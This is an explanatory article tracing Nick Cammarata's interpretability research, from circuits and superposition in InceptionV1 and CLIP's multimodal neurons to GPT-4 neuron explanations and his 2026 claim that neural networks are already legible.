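# Nick Cammarata's X posts on interpretability, AI minds and alignment

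## 2019 to 2021: neurons and circuits in image models

Nick Cammarata is an AI researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. He was at OpenAI when he and a few colleagues began studying image-recognition networks neuron by neuron, and he is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His public record consists of short posts on X as @nickcammarata, several co-authored papers, and one long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

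The early papers appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Several list Cammarata as first author, including *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), the collection containing the group's articles, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). In 2023 OpenAI published a project he had started on automatically explaining the neurons of language models. At Goodfire he co-authored *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. For 2019 to 2021, the substance is in the Distill papers, and his later argument is mostly with them.

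### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of many computing units called neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs one number, its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when that number is high. To compute it, the neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights set during training and adds up the results. A function called ReLU then turns any negative total into zero.

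A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's snout. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that carries out a recognisable computation, such as detecting a car from wheels below and windows above. A polysemantic neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what its connections are for.

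Superposition is the hypothesis that polysemantic neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has neurons. It does so by giving the features overlapping directions, where a direction is a particular mixture of neuron activations. Cammarata and his colleagues used the word in 2020. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which he did not work on, supplied the mathematics. Its small model compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *Wx*, then approximates the original as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a set of adjustable offsets.

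In a simple example, two neurons store three features, A, B and C, and the offsets are zero. The neurons are the axes of a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. An input is stored as the sum of the arrows of its active features. The reading for a feature is how far the resulting point lies along that feature's arrow. If only A is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) for each of B and C, although neither is present. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of false reading interference. Here the ReLU removes it completely because both false readings are negative.

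Two active features are another matter:

| Active features | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both at full strength, each cancels half of the other. If B is only half as strong as A, B's reading falls to zero, and if all three are at full strength, all three readings are zero. The ReLU can't correct this because the interference lowers readings that should be positive.

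So the scheme helps only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is independently active on one input in a hundred, two or more are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand, which a network can probably tolerate. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a model with five features and two dimensions. It learned only the two most important features when the data was dense, but stored more when the data was sparse, in directions that were not all at right angles. They did not claim that real networks arrange features the same way, and in *Toy Models of Superposition* they rated the geometry among the results least certain to carry over to real networks.

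Someone who recorded only one neuron in the example would call it polysemantic. If A lies along the first axis, the second neuron's activation doesn't change for A, rises for B and falls for C, and nothing about B and C explains why they share a neuron. Researchers later adopted sparse autoencoders for this situation. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a larger set of features, with few active at once. Given many pairs of values from the two neurons, it should recover A, B and C.

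### The three claims of "Zoom In"

In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began explaining neurons in terms of their weights. Cammarata extended this work to much larger circuits and made a detailed study of the neurons that detect curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) set out the programme, proposing that single neurons and even single weights were worth serious investigation, much as cells were for early microscopists. Olah wrote most of the text. Cammarata helped develop the framing and added a comparison with systems biology, the study of recurring patterns in networks such as those of genes. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

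"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims and labels all of them speculative. It cites Theodor Schwann as a precedent, who in 1839 made three claims about cells, the last of which was badly wrong.

The claim about features is that they are the basic unit of a network, that they correspond to directions (often just single neurons), and that people can rigorously study and understand them. Curve detectors were the showpiece. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and they come in families, one member for each orientation. Olah and colleagues tested them in seven ways:

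- They generated an image from scratch to make a detector fire, and got curves.
- They looked up the photographs that excited it most.
- They drew artificial curves at many angles.
- They rotated photographs until one detector fell silent and its neighbour started up.
- They read a procedure for detecting curves off the incoming weights.
- They checked that the later neurons which draw on the detectors have some use for curves, as circle and spiral detectors do.
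- They set fresh weights by hand, from their own understanding, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

This is a strong case for curve detectors, though it doesn't rule out a rare second trigger. The wider claim that the typical neuron is understandable had weaker support. It rested on thousands of hours of looking at neurons and the group's experience that puzzling ones usually turned out to have a simple explanation.

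The claim about circuits is that the weights between features also make sense. In the five-by-five grid of weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the later neuron. A larger circuit detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and a later neuron that responds to either. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because a neuron that fired for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much easier to build. They also stressed that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit a weight.

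Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the weakest evidence, which Olah and colleagues called "anecdotal". They had found two kinds of early-layer feature, curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four networks of different design. If universality holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features that applies to many networks. Otherwise, they have to start again with each important model.

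### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 did not represent a single concept. It fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was truly polysemantic, rather than detecting one visual detail that these things share, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes. Their evidence came from feature visualisation, which generates an image that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each complete in itself. They thought such neurons were a serious problem for the whole programme, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider individually. They hoped that someone might later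 "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or train networks that never mix their features.

The other finding seemed to show where such mixtures come from. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Its outgoing connections spread over several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than leading to another, perhaps better, car detector, as one would expect.

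The group was struck that the network already had a clean car neuron and only afterwards mixed the car signal with something else. This meant the mixture couldn't be put down to a failure to learn the difference between cars and dogs. They concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and named the phenomenon superposition. Their explanation was that mixing saves the network a neuron, and a later layer can still tell whether a dog or a car is present because the two seldom appear in the same photograph. High-dimensional geometry made this plausible. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere far less than the −0.5 in the three-feature example.

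The essay rested a large claim on one circuit. The connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons were there in the weights, but the essay argued from geometry that later layers recover the car from the mixture. Cammarata now thinks he misinterpreted both cases. In the 2026 essay, he counts himself among the many researchers whom this evidence convinced that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), on the news site newsroomamerica.com, describes him as long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

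### "Multimodal Neurons" and CLIP

The group's next major subject was CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. It was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, according to Kahn (2021) in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*. CLIP has a vision side and a language side, which are trained to agree on which caption goes with which image. In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported on neurons near the end of the vision side.

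The best known of these neurons fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. The name "multimodal" comes from neuroscience. In 2005 researchers described single neurons in the human brain that responded to a particular person in any form. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. Cammarata compared these neurons to the ones in CLIP, and the comparison became the paper's framing.

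The training task partly explains this. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and an image of his name have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels, but people write similar captions for them. To match images with captions, the vision side needs some internal quantity that goes up for all three. The language side probably forms broad topics from words alone, so the vision side has to develop visual counterparts. The weighted sum described earlier is enough for this, because several quite different features in earlier layers can each increase the same total. The neuron can respond to the written name only when it appears in the picture, because the vision side never receives the caption.

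In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* the group warned against reading too much into such neurons and compared them to topics. A Barack Obama neuron also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for breakfast. Cammarata did much of the measuring behind this. Researchers often look only at the images that activate a neuron most, but he sampled the whole range of activation and sorted more than 1,500 images by hand. For a Donald Trump neuron, over 90% of the images at the very top of the range had to do with Trump. Images further down showed associates such as Mike Pence. Images with negative values, which the ReLU discards, showed Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags, and Cammarata found that negative values often made sense in this way. An East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which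 are far more common, mostly tracked ethnicity, so a description based only on its strongest activations would have been wrong.

The group checked 50 neurons from the layer and judged 38 of them interpretable, or 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another nine were polysemantic, though each of their separate meanings was clear, and the group couldn't make sense of the remaining three. The group judged by eye, using generated images, top photographs and top words, which is a much looser test than the one the curve detectors had passed.

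Cammarata also found that CLIP combines neurons to represent many complex emotions as sums of simpler ones. "Jealous" is roughly success plus grumpiness, and "bored" is roughly relaxation plus grumpiness. The team could not explain every concept this way. OpenAI said in its announcement of the paper that CLIP could often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but that the team had found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination of "California" and "city" that accounted for this.

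The team found one neuron that linked the Middle East with terrorism and another that fired both for dark-skinned people and for gorillas. They also found that written words could overpower the rest of an image. When they pasted the word "pizza" over a photograph of a chihuahua eight times, the model assigned pizza a probability of 83.7%. Adding the word "trash" over about 8% of the pixels made the model classify 95.4% of a set of test photographs as waste containers. The team found some of these attacks by browsing for neurons that seemed sensitive to text, so they had correctly predicted some of the network's failures by inspecting its parts. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, told Kahn that the findings were perhaps evidence that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think".

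The paper did not settle why some neurons have several meanings. It agreed with the earlier conclusion about the cat-and-car neuron, but noted that the meanings of polysemantic neurons in CLIP often had suspicious links. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responded to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group share letters, and the neuron seemed to have spread from those letters to everything associated with each word. Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined". They suggested that the overlaps might be coincidence, since there are many chances for two words to look alike, or might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The idea took up only a few paragraphs, but five years later Cammarata described it as the first appearance of what he calls recursive generalization, in which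 a neuron that starts with one function develops related ones.

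## 2020 to mid-2026: language models, automated explanations and posts on AI minds

Cammarata was pessimistic because he took superposition seriously. If a neuron groups related things, such as many kinds of car, the grouping is a clue to how the network works. But under superposition, a network also groups unrelated things, and it could do so in many almost equally good ways. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing from finding out which of them share a neuron. In his 2026 essay, Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers would have to unfold before they could study it.

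InceptionV1 seemed to bear this out. The group found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer, which suggested that the cat-and-car neuron was not an oddity. In 2023, two studies, one of which Cammarata had started, reported similarly discouraging results for language models.

### Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its neurons are in MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately, so a neuron has one activation per token. GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-weight model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons (6,400 in each of 48 layers), far too many for people to inspect by hand.

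Cammarata's idea was to have GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, write the explanations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit him with the idea and with showing that a simple version worked. William Saunders came up with the scoring. The method has three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out:

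1. The researchers run a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and pick out the excerpts on which a given neuron fires most strongly. GPT-4 receives these excerpts, with the activation for each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

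A description can be right about one of the things a neuron responds to and still score badly. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on two tokens out of ten, "cat" and "car", and 0 on the rest. If the description mentions only cars, the prediction is 10 for "car" and 0 for everything else. The real activations average 2 and the predicted ones average 1. The products of each token's real and predicted deviations from these averages add up to 80. The squared deviations add up to 160 for the real activations and 90 for the predictions, so the correlation is 80/√(160 × 90), or 0.67. If the neuron instead has an activation of 10 on five tokens out of 50, and the description covers only one of them, the correlation is 0.43.

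Correlation was itself a stand-in for a more direct test. In that test, the researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token change. They also measure the change when they fix the neuron at its average value. The score is

1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average),

so a perfect description gets 1 and one that is no better than the average gets 0. This was expensive to compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation after finding that it tracked the direct test reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions that scored higher.

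The score also depends on the choice of text. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any of the activity that a description is supposed to predict. The group therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. This mixture favors neurons with one dominant behavior and several weaker ones, because the dominant behavior makes up more of the test.

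Most scores were low, especially in later layers. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. OpenAI said in its announcement that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting".

Cammarata now cites a higher figure, saying the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure", which would be about 5,200 neurons. He does not give the cut-off score, but it was probably about 0.7, since Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 on the mixed excerpts is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions account for about half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

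### Reading the 1.7%

Some of the other 98.3% of neurons may still have been intelligible. A neuron can get a low score because it has several unrelated jobs, because GPT-4 missed its pattern, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good description. Jeff Wu, who co-led the project, told TechCrunch that some neurons responded to five or six things with no visible connection, while others had a pattern that GPT-4 was unable to find. Slashdot carried his remarks in *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those people wrote. Changing the explained model's activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output, raised the scores, so some of the difficulty came from the model's design.

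The method also did not account for a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences, and a description of the text that activates it can't show which.

Another weakness was the reliance on the strongest activations, which Cammarata's own work on CLIP, notably on the East Africa neuron, had already shown to be risky. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that descriptions scored best when GPT-4 saw only the five excerpts with the strongest activations, and that adding weaker ones made the descriptions worse.

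The high scores are open to doubt too. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied two stricter tests to the GPT-4 descriptions. They checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to the described concept and on nothing else. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model uses them to handle that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". So the 1.7% may include neurons that nobody really understood, and a better investigator might have understood some of the rest. The figure comes from one procedure applied to one model from 2019, so it is weak evidence about neurons in general.

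Bills and colleagues expected the procedure to improve, and some of their pessimism applied only to its first version. Cammarata built an early prototype of a revision step in which GPT-4 proposes possible counterexamples to its description of a neuron, then rewrites the description based on how the neuron responds to them. This step raised the scores. Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann later led the development of MAIA, a system for studying image models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images to run its own experiments on a neuron, generating or editing pictures and using the results to choose what to try next. For artificial neurons whose meaning the researchers knew in advance, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

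Larger explainer models improved the scores slowly, but larger subject models made them much worse. This was discouraging in 2023 because safety researchers most wanted to understand the largest models.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

One of the project's experiments suggested that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. The researchers started with random directions, which are mixtures of neurons. They had GPT-4 describe a direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the predictions made from that description, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

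One would expect this if the network stores its features in overlapping directions. But the procedure searched for directions with high scores and did not select neurons by score, so some of the gap must be due to the search.

The other bleak result of 2023 came from Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a rubric to rate the neurons of a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

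This result and the GPT-2 one were persuasive together because they had different weaknesses. GPT-4's limitations as an explainer could account for some of the low scores in GPT-2, but not for a rater's failure to form a hypothesis about a neuron in Anthropic's model. Anthropic's model was tiny and had only one layer, so its neurons might have been unusually messy, but GPT-2 XL had 48 layers and its scores were also low.

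If neurons were hopeless to interpret, researchers needed another unit to study. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on their model's activations and found the resulting features much easier to interpret than the neurons. OpenAI also adopted the approach, and its *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, including one for phrases that describe things, especially people, as flawed.

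The drawback is that researchers then study a second model's approximation of the network. Cammarata grants that there may be no alternative if the network really is a knot. But he complains that researchers in this period came up with ideas about which features should exist, designed ever more sophisticated ways to extract them, and usually ignored the original neurons.

By the end of 2025, some prominent researchers had lowered their ambitions further. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now preferred to work directly on problems it considered important for making advanced AI go well. Doubts like Cammarata's about understanding networks in detail were therefore fairly common by the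 time he gave his up.

### What GPT-3's answers reveal

Few of Cammarata's posts about the minds of AI models are easy to trace. The best documented is a 2020 reply about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year. Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 was good at simple factual questions but also answered absurd ones as if they made sense. For example, it answered "two" when he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

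Cammarata replied that the outcome depended on "the prelude before the conversation", which should establish what the AI can and can't do. He wrote that GPT-3 was not trying to be right but "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". The essay *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* includes the exchange but does not give the day he posted his reply.

The reasoning is that GPT-3 continues text, so if a transcript shows an AI that answers every question, the most likely continuation of an absurd question is an absurd answer, whatever else the model could have produced. Cammarata wrote a prelude that introduced "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and he added two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then began to use the phrase. When the essay's author asked it how many bonks are in a quoit, it gave the first token of "yo be real"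 a probability of 36%, compared with 17.5% for the first token of an ordinary answer. When the author forced GPT-3 to start with the latter, it said that a quoit has two bonks.

Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky. The author therefore ran a larger test, with more examples in the prelude:

| Type of question | Classified correctly as sensible or nonsense |
| --- | --- |
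| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Questions about physically impossible acts | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions with unknowable answers | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense questions | 14 of 15 |

This supports Cammarata's narrower point. GPT-3 had information that helped separate sense from nonsense, but Lacker's test did not reveal it. A bad answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

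It is less clear what GPT-3 was detecting. At first it rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples that began with "How" were nonsense. It got the perfect score in the first row only after the author added two sensible "How" questions. GPT-3 also rejected three reasonable questions about rainbows in Hawaii, which resembled one of the nonsense examples. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that a later version of the prompt was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and the results for unknowable questions fit that suspicion. GPT-3 did reject a question about how many eyes a foot has while correctly answering the same question about a spider, which is some evidence that it could detect nonsense. But people ask about spiders' eyes far more often than about feet's, so this result also fits Davis's suspicion.

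All of this concerns representation, meaning the information a model holds and can use. Whether GPT-3 experienced anything is a separate question, which Cammarata did not address in his reply. His reply suggests a reason for caution about what models say about themselves, although he didn't draw this conclusion there. If GPT-3's answers follow the character that the prelude sets up, a statement that it is happy or suffering could also be part of that character, and a different prelude might produce the opposite statement.

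Cammarata also posted about using GPT-3 as a journal. In *GPT-3 Is the Best Journal I've Ever Used*, Dan Shipper says he got the idea from tweets by Cammarata that he had seen "over the years", and presents Cammarata as agreeing that such conversations can offer some of the support of a friend or therapist. Shipper's account doesn't show exactly what Cammarata claimed or when.

Shipper's own experiments fit the point about preludes. With different instructions, the same model played Socrates, a psychoanalyst and an expert in Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the self as made up of many parts. He found several of these roles useful. To play them, GPT-3 had to pick up on what he wrote about his feelings and respond fittingly. It did not need feelings of its own, just as CLIP did not need to be jealous to represent jealousy as success plus grumpiness. Shipper felt that a robot's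 sympathy meant somewhat less, since it takes the robot little effort to say that it understands.

A limited search found no post in which Cammarata says whether AI systems are conscious or have valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. He may have written about either on X, but his remarks on GPT-3 and his research on neurons don't imply a position on them.

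## Autumn 2026: the case that neural networks are already legible

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata posted on X that large neural networks may be far easier to understand than researchers had assumed, according to a Chinese press account, DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). The post announced the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he withdraws the conclusion he had helped draw from InceptionV1. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis. Neurons in a network he calls clean can still respond to several things. He claims that those things usually belong together for a reason researchers can find, so they can study the network directly without training a second model to untangle it.

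### The two old cases

Cammarata now thinks that neuron 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, detects a sharp V shape that flares outward. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, and DeepTech reports that soft, round shapes suppress it. The flames and water are the best evidence for the new reading, because a V detector would respond to them, and we wouldn't expect that of a neuron that stored "cat" and "car" together to save space.

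In 2020, Olah and colleagues considered whether the neuron responded to a visual detail shared by cats and cars. They rejected the idea because the images they generated for the neuron contained whole cat faces and whole car fronts. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese account, reports that Cammarata thinks the method of generating those images was at fault. It changes an image step by step in whatever way raises the neuron's activation, and because the training photographs included many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images. Cammarata retuned the procedure so that the generated images activate the network much as real photographs do. He also looked at what pushes the neuron's weighted sum below zero, which the ReLU hides, and found round faces, balls and wheels.

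The V-shape explanation fits cat faces and car fronts better than cat legs, which the neuron also fired for. Drawing plain Vs of different sizes and angles, as the group once drew artificial curves, would test the idea more directly.

The other case was the car neuron whose connections spread over several apparent dog neurons. The 2020 reading was that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later layers to recover. In the earlier example with three features and two neurons, a later neuron can recover A by weighting the two neurons in the proportions of A's arrow. To recover the car feature in InceptionV1, a later neuron would have to weight the dog neurons in the proportions that the car neuron feeds into them. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination".

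According to Leiphone, he traced the circuit with AI agents, cut connections to see what changed, and concluded that the dog neurons detect any roughly symmetrical object that faces the camera. The images generated for these neurons show dogs because dogs are so common in the training data. A car seen from the front also faces the camera, so the car neuron has an ordinary reason to connect to the dog neurons. Later car and dog circuits can both use this pose information without having to extract "car" from it.

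Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019. It was the only such example they published, and Cammarata has neither seen another nor heard of one from anyone else. If his new reading is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real circuit is not superposition. The mathematics of Elhage and colleagues is unaffected because it concerns what a network could do, and other networks might still use superposition.

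### Better architectures and a layer of ten neurons

Cammarata blames the mess in the rest of InceptionV1's last layer on architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and on weak tools that made them look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

DeepTech and Leiphone both report that figure for ConvNeXt, a more modern image-recognition design, not for the original InceptionV1. Among other differences, ConvNeXt has residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. In InceptionV1, any information a late layer uses must pass through neurons in every earlier layer. Residual connections let information bypass those neurons, which may be why the later layers no longer overflow.

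Cammarata has both better tools and a better network than he had in 2020. But when he retrains the original architecture today, its deep layers are still messy, so the better tools can't account for all of the improvement.

Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found it broadly legible at every size. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has several neurons for specific cars. He sees this as evidence that a network with too few neurons makes its concepts coarser rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron.

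Cammarata did run a harsher version of this test on InceptionV1. Leiphone places it in layer 3b, an early layer that information can't bypass. He cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One of the remaining neurons detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors that had each responded most to a different orientation, and two others detected various round shapes. Leiphone describes all ten remaining neurons as interpretable, whereas superposition would seem to predict that each would have a mix of unrelated functions. Leiphone also mistakenly says that all 480 original neurons detected curves. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in Distill, counts ten curve neurons in 3b.

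The result counts against arbitrary packing, but less than it first appears. Superposition helps only when features are rare, and features this early in an image network are fairly common. *Curve Detectors* reports that a curve detector fires at about 10% of positions in an image. If the layer's other neurons fire about as often, about 48 of the 480 are active at a typical position. Ten neurons can't keep that many features apart in any arrangement, so the toy model also predicts that the network will drop most distinctions and keep a few important ones. A layer that stores thousands of rare things, such as people's names, would be a better place to try the experiment.

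Leiphone also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together, so one would hope for narrower features. But a poorly trained autoencoder could produce broader ones even in a network whose neurons did mix concepts.

### Recursive generalization

Many neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata offers another explanation for this, recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins with one function and grows offshoots as training continues. Those offshoots can grow offshoots of their own.

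Cammarata gives the example of a language-model neuron that at first detected "iy". It grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't. Much the same text follows "diy" and "do it yourself", so an output that helps later layers after one will probably help after the other, and training can strengthen the connections that make the neuron fire for both. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably notice that it responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" without seeing that "diy" connects them, and call it polysemantic.

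Goh and colleagues suggested something similar in 2021 for CLIP's conjoined neurons, such as the one for Philadelphia and Philip. Cammarata calls that passage a "forgotten subsection" and says that at the time he had not watched neurons grow during training. He now has, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. In the retrained InceptionV1, he followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

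The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What shares a neuron | Unrelated things that seldom interfere | Things linked by a chain of small steps |
| How a new meaning arrives in training | It need not resemble the old ones | It is close to something the neuron already detects |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | More unrelated things per neuron | Broader concepts |
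| What later layers do | Recover the separate features | Use the neuron's output as it stands |
| What the grouping reveals | Almost nothing | How the network came to relate things |

If recursive generalization is the usual case, polysemantic neurons are much less of an obstacle to reading circuits, because a researcher can often treat five related meanings as one.

A chain of small steps is easy to invent afterwards. Leiphone describes a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends up at broccoli. With that many steps, a person could connect most pairs of objects. The order in which a neuron acquires its meanings is much better evidence, because the explanation only works if "diy" comes before "do it yourself". It would also help to take meanings at random from different neurons and see how often people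 find equally convincing chains between them.

### What 90% means in Qwen3-32B

The language-model part of the essay relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

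A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Both signs matter in a model like Qwen because of how its neurons work. Each one computes two weighted sums, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and its activation is

SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. If *g* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −3, the same values of *u* give only about −0.3 and 0.3. So the gate largely determines whether the neuron has much effect, and when the gate is open, the sign of *u* determines which pole is active.

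Counting poles separately makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons.

Whether a neuron counts as doing "one thing" also depends on the threshold. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and about steam engines. An auditor who counts only the strong activations will find one job, but may find three after including the weak ones. Auditors also have to define "strong". Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 20, and it exceeds 10 on one token in 10,000 and 2 on one token in 100. Counting everything above half the maximum covers one token in 10,000, while counting the top 1% covers everything above 2, or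 a hundred times as many tokens. Auditors must then decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

Some neurons appear to have extra jobs because of the tools used to study them. One tool used only the preceding text to interpret the Titanic neuron, which hid the fact that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata says closer inspection of "unrelated jobs" almost always turns up something like this. That is encouraging, but if researchers re-examine only the neurons that look messy, their corrections can only raise the share of clean ones. They would need to inspect a sample of the apparently clean ones just as closely.

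He estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, based on strong activations in smaller samples that he examined more carefully. He doesn't attach much importance to any single score, and says he included one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. He cares more about why things share a neuron than how many do.

The 2023 figure of 1.7% and the 2026 figure of 90% don't measure a rise in interpretability, because the models, tools and standards were all different, as DeepTech points out. The 2023 score depended on how well a description predicted activations, whereas the Qwen audit counted how many jobs a pole has. A pole with one job can still score poorly on the 2023 test if its description doesn't predict how strongly it fires. A fair comparison would apply one procedure to both models.

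*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support using a different method, which looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This is weaker than the claim about jobs, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

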